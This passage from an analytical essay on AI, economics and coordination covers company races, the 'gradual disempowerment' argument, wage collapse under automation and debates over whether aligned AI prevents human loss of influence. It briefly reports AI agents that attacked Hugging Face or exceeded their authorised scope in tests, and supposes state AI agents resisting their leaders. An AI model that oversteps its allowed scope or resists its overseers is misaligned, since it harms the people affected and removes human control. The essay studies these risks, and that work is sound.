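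Critch answered by describing two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group emerges that cares only about efficiency and power. Its companies help that culture pull ahead, so the other culture allows a similar group to grow, and each step is too small to alarm a regulator. Christiano asked why such a group would beat people who care about human welfare but also invest for the future. Critch replied that people who want influence often find it easiest to invest in the efficient companies or copy them. He also borrowed an idea from Wei Dai, another writer on the forum, that groups with uniform values coordinate more easily.

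Christiano doubted this would apply to competing companies. American manufacturers gain nothing by giving their methods to Chinese rivals, even if both want to produce as much as possible. Critch thought two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Economists would agree, because when one monopoly supplies another, each adds its own markup, and both can earn more by reducing the combined markup. But companies that serve people could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why they would lose. Critch's argument is more convincing about how boards lose control than about why an owner who kept control would have to stop spending on people.

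### Bargaining as the way out

If the boards' problem is that they can't agree, better bargaining would solve it. One commenter asked why the AI chief executives wouldn't propose an agreement to their boards and then negotiate it with the other companies. Kosoy suggested that AI systems that each served their owner well could work out for themselves how to cooperate.

This resembles an argument that Ronald Coase made in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If people have clear rights and bargaining costs them nothing, they can reach an efficient agreement about the harm they do to each other. Coase stressed that bargaining usually costs something. Each board would need to verify that the others were keeping their promises, and negotiating at all might break antitrust law, which Critch named as one obstacle. In the example, each company earns $100 million with an agreement and $50 million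 without one, so a regulator who looked only at profits might mistake the agreement for a cartel.

An agreement doesn't have to include everyone. Suppose four of the ten companies make a binding promise to continue their reviews while the other six stop. The four earn about $57 million each, more than the $50 million they would each earn if all ten stopped. A group of three wouldn't be worth joining, since its members would earn only about $49 million each. However, the six companies outside the group of four earn about $79 million each, so every company would prefer that others signed.

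Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the discussion, thought governments could solve the problem because only a few of them matter. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. Shulman argued that if leaders had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn them that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including them. The leaders would then have as much reason to make a deal as they have to avoid nuclear war.

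Critch was less confident. He put the chance at 10% or more that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their AI this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at about 3% at most. Another commenter described how honest advisers could overestimate their own skill in a military crisis and persuade leaders to make threats that led to war. Shulman replied that AI systems powerful enough to be given such authority should also be able to forecast the danger. He added that the more important coordination problems would probably arise earlier, between the people developing AI.

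### The race among AI developers in 2026

Five years later, in February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic provided a partial test when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

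The example with ten companies explains this condition. A company that continues its reviews alone earns $35 million, but it would earn $50 million if it stopped them like the others. A company so far ahead that it loses no business by doing reviews would choose to continue them, because stopping would gain it nothing and add $5 million to its own expected losses. Anthropic behaved much like one of Critch's boards, relaxing its restraint because it couldn't rely on anyone else's. However, no competitor had promised anything in return for Anthropic's earlier promise.

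*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is closer to what Christiano expected. It openly describes the danger and proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". A few days later, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

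A company loses much less business by accepting evaluators than by slowing down, so it isn't surprising that companies agreed on evaluators first. Evaluators could still make a later agreement on pace easier, because those working inside a company can check whether it has kept its promises.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. None of the reported terms limits how fast the companies develop AI. In the example's terms, the companies promised to continue their reviews but did not agree on a charge for stopping them.

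Governments have gone little further. Four days before the accord, the United States announced a series of talks with China, with the next due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). This is an early step towards the kind of deal Shulman had in mind, but Trump has also promised never to "stifle" AI.

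Some companies slowed down without any agreement. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it shelved the release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is consistent with the example, in which a company will continue reviews whatever its rivals do if stopping them adds more than $20 million to its own expected losses. Such pauses show that companies respond to danger when they expect to bear the losses themselves, but are weaker evidence that companies will protect others.

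So far, the evidence partly supports both sides. The warnings and proposals that Christiano expected did appear, but the companies have agreed mainly on measures that lose them little business, which fits Critch's worry. It is too early to say whether they will agree on pace. The executives also disagree about how dangerous the race is, and a company that expects no disaster has no reason to give up business to prevent one.

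### AI systems as bargainers

People led these negotiations, so the outcome is weak evidence of how well AI systems would bargain for their owners. It is better evidence for Shulman's prediction that the hard coordination problems would come first, between developers. Christiano also assumes that owners can trust their AI advisers, and OpenAI couldn't trust the agents it was testing in July.

In the experiments with AI systems, pricing programs and OpenAI's agents often coordinated well, but the agents in the energy experiment, which couldn't communicate, did not. None of the experiments involved AI systems negotiating a binding agreement for owners with different interests.

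AI systems might remove one obstacle that human negotiators face. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, and either might value it more, no voluntary way of bargaining guarantees every worthwhile trade unless an outsider subsidises it. Each side has a reason to misstate its value to get a better price. An AI negotiator could perhaps let the other side inspect its instructions, which a person can't do. This would help only if the instructions reliably showed how the system would behave, and outsiders already find that hard to check with Claude's constitution.

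Better bargaining also protects only the people represented in it. Suppose faster decisions save each of the ten companies an extra $60 million. Each then earns $110 million if they all stop their reviews and $100 million if they all continue. Ten AI chief executives that bargained perfectly would agree to stop the reviews, however much a disaster would harm everyone else. To protect other people, someone would have to make the companies pay for the damage they risk, or give those people a say in the agreement.

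## An economy that no longer needs human labour

People who have no part in such agreements still have some protection today, because companies need them as workers and customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI removed this need, people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power, and that the loss could become permanent. The companies in Critch's production web also stop needing people, but Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to the governments that people would turn to for help.

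### The argument in six steps

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because none of these systems works without human labour and thought.
3. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, people become less necessary. Their deliberate efforts then have less effect too. A strike, for example, achieves little if machines can do the strikers' jobs.
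4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one domain cause losses in the others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.
6. In the end people can't command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

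Kulveit and colleagues point out that the American economy still consists mostly of people making things for other people. Consumer spending is about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even culture has depended on keeping people alive, because an ideology that killed all its followers would disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after its human followers had died.

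This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. Competition pushes companies towards it, as in Critch's story, and a government that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Young people also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that they expect machines to have soon. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose influence even if every AI system met its own local goals.

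Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems, and define it as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want (individually or collectively)". An aligned institution needn't be ethical or just. The definition includes no operator and no target fixed beforehand, so it is much broader than the narrow sense Großmann describes. It also depends on wants that culture helps to shape, which causes the same problem as with social media feeds. But Kulveit and colleagues use it to make a testable claim, that institutions serve people better when they depend on people more.

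### A wage that nobody can live on

An example with invented numbers illustrates the economic part of the argument. Suppose 100 people do the same job for $12 an hour, and each needs to earn $5 an hour to pay for food and housing. Then someone invents a machine that does the job equally well for $2 an hour, including electricity and manufacture. No employer will now pay a person more than $2, so the wage falls to $2. The service also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and machines do the additional work. The table shows what happens in one hour.

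| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wage, and price of an hour's work | $12 | $2 |
| Hours of work that customers buy | 100 | 300 |
| Income of all 100 workers | $1,200 | $200 |
| Living costs of all 100 workers | $500 | $500 |

Customers save $10 on each of the 100 hours they were already buying, for a total of $1,000. If demand rises in a straight line as the price falls, the 200 extra hours they now buy are worth $7 each to them on average and cost $2, so they gain another $1,000. The workers lose $1,000, which leaves society as a whole $1,000 an hour better off. Output has tripled, and every trade was voluntary.

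The workers' loss is a pecuniary externality, like a baker's loss when a competitor opens and the price of bread falls. The result can also be Pareto efficient, because any money that brought the workers up to $5 would have to come from somebody else. So this needn't be a "market failure", even though 100 people can't afford to live.

Standard models of a whole economy rule out starvation by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. In *Walrasian Equilibrium Without Survival* (1995), Jeffrey Coles and Peter Hammond dropped this assumption and showed that a competitive market can still be efficient when some people starve. Amartya Sen had already argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that many people died in famines because their work bought too little food, even where there was enough food for everyone.

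An economist could still look for a market failure here, because no insurer sells a policy against the end of wages. In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when people can't insure themselves against a risk, effects that work through prices can make an economy inefficient. But such a policy would help only people who bought it before wages fell, so someone born after the wage had fallen to $2 would still need another source of income.

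### Whether the wage would fall that far

In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that wages must collapse. Even if machines do everything better than people, a machine doing one job can't do another at the same time. Suppose machines are scarce and each could earn $50 an hour designing medicines. Using one for the job in the example then costs $50 an hour, not $2, and an employer might pay a person almost as much to do it. The wage falls to $2 only if manufacturers can keep building machines until no better-paid work is left for the machines to do.

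Scarce machines could also make people poorer. If machines compete with people for land or energy, rents and electricity bills rise. If living costs in the example rose from $5 to $8, a worker who earns $2 would need $6 of support instead of $3. Goldstein and Salib accept that their argument fails when AI runs short of the same resources people need to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on simulations by Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over the remaining human tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, because cheap machine work raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. They then collapse before machines have taken over every task. If this is right, rising wages during the first years of automation wouldn't show that the danger had passed.

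Goldstein and Salib add that people may go on paying extra for human work in some jobs, as they might for a human priest or a live musician. How much employment this could provide is unclear, since the customers would also need an income.

### Who pays for the transfers

An economist would treat the $2 wage as a problem of distribution. Customers gain $2,000 an hour in the example, so they could give each worker the missing $3 for a total of $300, or 15% of their gain. They could instead use $1,000 to restore the workers' old income and still be $1,000 better off.

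How much they should pay depends on the social welfare function. If it adds up dollars, the machine is acceptable without any transfer, but if it considers only the worst-off person, the machine is acceptable only if the workers get at least $10 an hour. Goldstein and Salib rely on a theorem that, under standard assumptions, a competitive market can reach any efficient distribution once the government has made the right transfers. On this view, people don't need to be useful to have a good life, as long as voters can decide who gets what.

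Kulveit and colleagues reply that the transfers need a government that still answers to voters. Suppose the government used to take a quarter of the $12 wage, or $3 an hour. A worker who now earns $2 pays no tax and needs $3 an hour of support. If the worker emigrated, it would once have cost the government $3 an hour and would now save it $3, so a government that cared only about its budget would now prefer the worker to leave. The state also gains power over people who depend on it for food. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that redistribution shifts the burden of alignment from the economy to the state.

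This part of the argument comes from political science. Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that states became more responsive to their people because rulers needed taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues also mention "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can afford to ignore their citizens. But the evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that oil generally hadn't made them more authoritarian.

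Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states fails anyway. In a typical rentier state, the government owns the oil, sells it abroad and needs only a few people to extract it. If citizens own the AI systems instead, the government needs these owners to keep production going and pay their taxes. The owners could withhold both, much as workers can strike. This power would protect the 100 workers only if they owned some of the machines.

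*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) proposes making the workers owners. The government would tax AI, give everyone money to invest, and let them spend only the returns, so that they wouldn't depend on a new decision each year to help them. A worker who needs $3 an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need a fund of $120,000 that returns 5%. Funds for all 100 workers would cost $12 million, or three years of the customers' gain.

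Such a fund makes people less dependent on the annual budget, but the state would still have to protect their property. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, explains that this protection matters more once people no longer earn wages. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing else.

### Markets and democracy under pressure

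Voters who don't want to starve will demand redistribution, and Goldstein and Salib expect democracies to provide it. Once people have the money, they remain the economy's main customers, even if machines make nearly everything. To explain why leaders would agree, Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory, which starts from the number of people whose support a leader needs. A leader who has $1,000 to give away and needs the support of five generals could offer them $200 each. If the leader needs 51 voters instead, the same money comes to less than $20 each, so it makes more sense to spend it on roads, schools and other things many people can use at once.

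The theory takes the number of supporters a ruler needs as given, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to change that number. A president who controls automated police and an automated army might no longer need 51 voters, or even five generals.

Goldstein and Salib's answer draws on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about why elites gave poor people the vote. Suppose the poor could credibly threaten a revolution in one year out of four, and the rich promised them $3 an hour. The poor would expect the rich to pay only in the dangerous years, so the promise would be worth $0.75 an hour on average. The right to vote is worth more because it is hard to take back once the danger has passed.

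If the threat of revolution disappeared permanently, the rich would have less reason to offer such a commitment or to keep one they had made. Goldstein and Salib doubt that it will disappear. New technology could give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and AI agents might have goals of their own that conflict with those of leaders. However, if a state's AI agents resisted its leaders, they might well be misaligned in the ordinary sense. AI agents would protect workers in this way only if alignment partly failed, and nothing ensures that they would take the workers' side.

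On a podcast of the research organisation Forethought, the two said their "null hypothesis" was that today's liberal institutions may already hold most of the answers. They compared current fears with those of Karl Marx, who also saw real pressures on wages but didn't foresee the welfare state. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom. But employers still needed workers while the welfare state grew, and governments needed them in two world wars. Democracy's record of coping with new machines therefore doesn't show how well it would cope after people had lost this kind of influence.

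*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Wages would fall before the state had automated its police and army, so workers could vote to slow automation while their votes still counted. Goldstein and Salib don't recommend waiting for this to happen by itself, and say institutions may need radical changes, partly because anyone who could copy AI voters cheaply could undermine an election.

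### What a full stomach leaves out

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they live comfortably but have less and less say. Relative disempowerment could look like success, with output growing, crime perhaps falling, and people living on generous payments while AI systems make most of the decisions about what to build.

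Economists could measure the risk of living on government payments. If the government has a 2% chance each year of ending the payments for good, the chance that it ends them within 50 years is 64%. A person who lives on them is worse off than one with a secure income of the same size, and a social welfare function can take this into account. It is harder to say what is wrong with living on the payments if they never stop.

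In *Externalities as a basis for regulation*, Claassen (2016) argues that economic analyses of externalities are utilitarian. They weigh costs against benefits, so they can't account for values such as freedom and justice. He compares externalities with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. To apply the principle, one has to know which effects count as harm. Claassen thinks that both the principle and the analysis of externalities need a theory of people's basic interests.

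This helps distinguish the baker from the 100 workers. Both suffer a pecuniary externality, but the baker loses some income, while the workers lose the means to stay alive. If survival is a basic interest, society has a reason to step in for the workers even if the outcome is efficient. If having a say in how one lives is also a basic interest, someone who receives $12 an hour that the government can withdraw at will has lost something, even if she can buy what she bought before.

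Claassen's argument can be made without the word "misalignment", and philosophers and lawyers have long defended rights on similar grounds. The argument also doesn't settle how much influence people are entitled to. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post about the paper, pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. For example, the English aristocracy lost much of its influence in the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret that today.

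Duvenaud uses the same history as a warning. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that the aristocrats owned all the land, had all the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people, such as factory owners, whose interests are also human interests. Whether it would be equally harmless for everyone to lose influence to AI systems depends on how those systems used it.

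### Whether aligned AI systems would prevent it

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the most convincing versions of the argument depend on either misaligned AI or power ending up with a few people. Workers may lose their wages, but the machines' earnings go to the people who own them. If AI systems earned wages themselves, competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever remained. He accepts that most people might lose their power this way, but he sees little reason why presidents and the heads of AI companies would, because, like Shulman, he expects honest AI advisers to warn them.

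Davidson guesses that a disaster in which everybody loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misalignment. He says his notes are very rough and based on a couple of days' work, so the estimate shouldn't be given much weight.

Jan Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment can happen without misalignment. If it means that AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection, he agrees that aligned AI would prevent the problem. That agreement doesn't settle much, because by the second standard almost any bad outcome would show that the AI wasn't aligned.

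Kulveit also questions whether the people formally in charge would keep their power. British officials do many things in the name of the king, who has almost no say in them. He expects a government's AI systems to similarly serve the institution rather than the person at the top. If they served the president personally, a republic would be turning into a dictatorship. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through conflict, not quiet drift. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered it.

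The comparison does reveal a gap in Korinek and Balwit's idea of direct alignment, which requires an operator with intentions. A ministry consists of thousands of officials, laws and procedures, so it may be unclear whose intentions its AI systems should follow. Economists and political scientists face the same difficulty when they try to explain an organisation's goals.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is sceptical for a different reason. He argues that if aligning AI takes few resources, people who want to keep their power can have their AI systems pursue it for them. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked him to imagine two teams of people and AI systems. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Those in team B give the same instruction but add that the people must stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A will win and that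 its people will no longer be in power.

Greenblatt replied that B's AI can compete exactly as A's does, and use the proceeds as B's people wish once the competition is over. Until then, B only has to keep its people alive, and feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1% of world output today. Others in the discussion objected that most people want more from life than food.

Greenblatt thinks he and Krueger mainly disagree about whether alignment has a one-time or a permanent cost. Suppose the teams start with equal wealth. If B loses a tenth of its wealth once and then keeps pace with A, it holds 47% of the total from then on. If B's wealth instead grows by 9% a year while A's grows by 10%, B's share falls to 29% after 100 years and 1% after 500. So even a small permanent cost would eventually make Krueger's prediction come true, although B would have a long time to look for a cheaper method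 or an agreement with A.

When nobody has solved alignment yet, even a single delay can greatly reduce the chance of winning with aligned AI. Greenblatt imagines that B may be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and that it spends one month on safety, which gives it a 50% chance of aligning its AI. B then stays in front only if its lead was more than a month, and the probability of that is one third. Its chance of winning with aligned AI is therefore one in six, compared with one in two if alignment took no time and always worked. Greenblatt would call this a problem of misaligned AI rather than gradual disempowerment.

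Krueger thinks people may accept such risks knowingly. An honest AI system might offer to build a successor that would beat every rival but had only a 90% chance of being aligned, and its owner might accept. If seven generations of successors each carried this risk independently, the chance that all seven were aligned would be 48%. Somebody might also accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system do as it pleases afterwards. In both cases the original system does what its owner wants, so direct alignment holds until the handover. Such a bargain imposes an externality on everyone else it affects.

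### What capable representatives could and couldn't do

Duvenaud has said that even giving every person a faithful AI representative might not solve the most important collective action problems. He isn't certain, and says his view depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

Goldstein and Salib expect bargaining to get easier, because AI could make it cheaper to gather information, detect fraud and check that people keep their promises. If bargaining were costless, as Coase imagined, the main remaining question would be who started with what.

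Smarter negotiators could also fail to agree. Suppose two governments would save $200 billion between them by ending an arms race, and each has an AI diplomat that can bind its side to accept no less than $120 billion. The side that commits first gets the larger share, but if both commit at once there is no deal. Duvenaud worries about races of this kind, and about less capable governments refusing agreements they don't fully understand. Krueger adds that parties who cooperate usually still have to argue over how to divide the gains, with no obviously correct answer.

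Davidson describes a further obstacle in his attempt to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment. Before one country's AI can trust a promise from another's, it may need to inspect the other system's code and training data. The other country won't allow this, because it can't yet trust the inspector. Davidson found the case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought gradual disempowerment unlikely.

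Some evidence suggests that intelligence helps groups cooperate. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped people by intelligence test score and had them play repeated games. Groups with higher scores learned to cooperate much more, especially when cooperation meant giving up a quick gain to avoid a later loss. The evidence from AI models is mixed, since larger models did better in GovSim but longer reasoning mostly didn't help in the energy experiment. These results concern patience and foresight more than disputes over who gets what, and the players in each group were roughly equal.

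People and AI systems may not be equal. Duvenaud compares people in the future to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, but the representatives can't stop the city from growing, and companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell, and then run out of money for rent.

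Whether this could happen to people depends on how fast their living costs rise. Suppose someone has $1 million and needs $30,000 in the first year. If her investments return 10% a year and her living costs rise by 10% a year, the money lasts 33 years, however rich the economy becomes. If her living costs rise by only 6% a year, the money never runs out. So Duvenaud's story holds only if the cost of land, energy or taxes rises about as fast as investments grow, and people have no other way of getting a share of that growth.

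Duvenaud noted at the time of the discussion that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter replied that the same rules would also keep most AI systems from investing, so the rules would concentrate wealth among a few people rather than transfer it to AI systems. The difference may not matter much to someone without savings.

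Better bargaining also does little for the 100 workers with the $2 wage. Their representatives could keep all of them on strike, but employers would replace them with machines at $2 an hour. The workers have no collective action problem left to solve in that market, because the outcome is already efficient. Their representatives could help them vote for a transfer, which would work as long as the people who control the machines still had to accept the election result.
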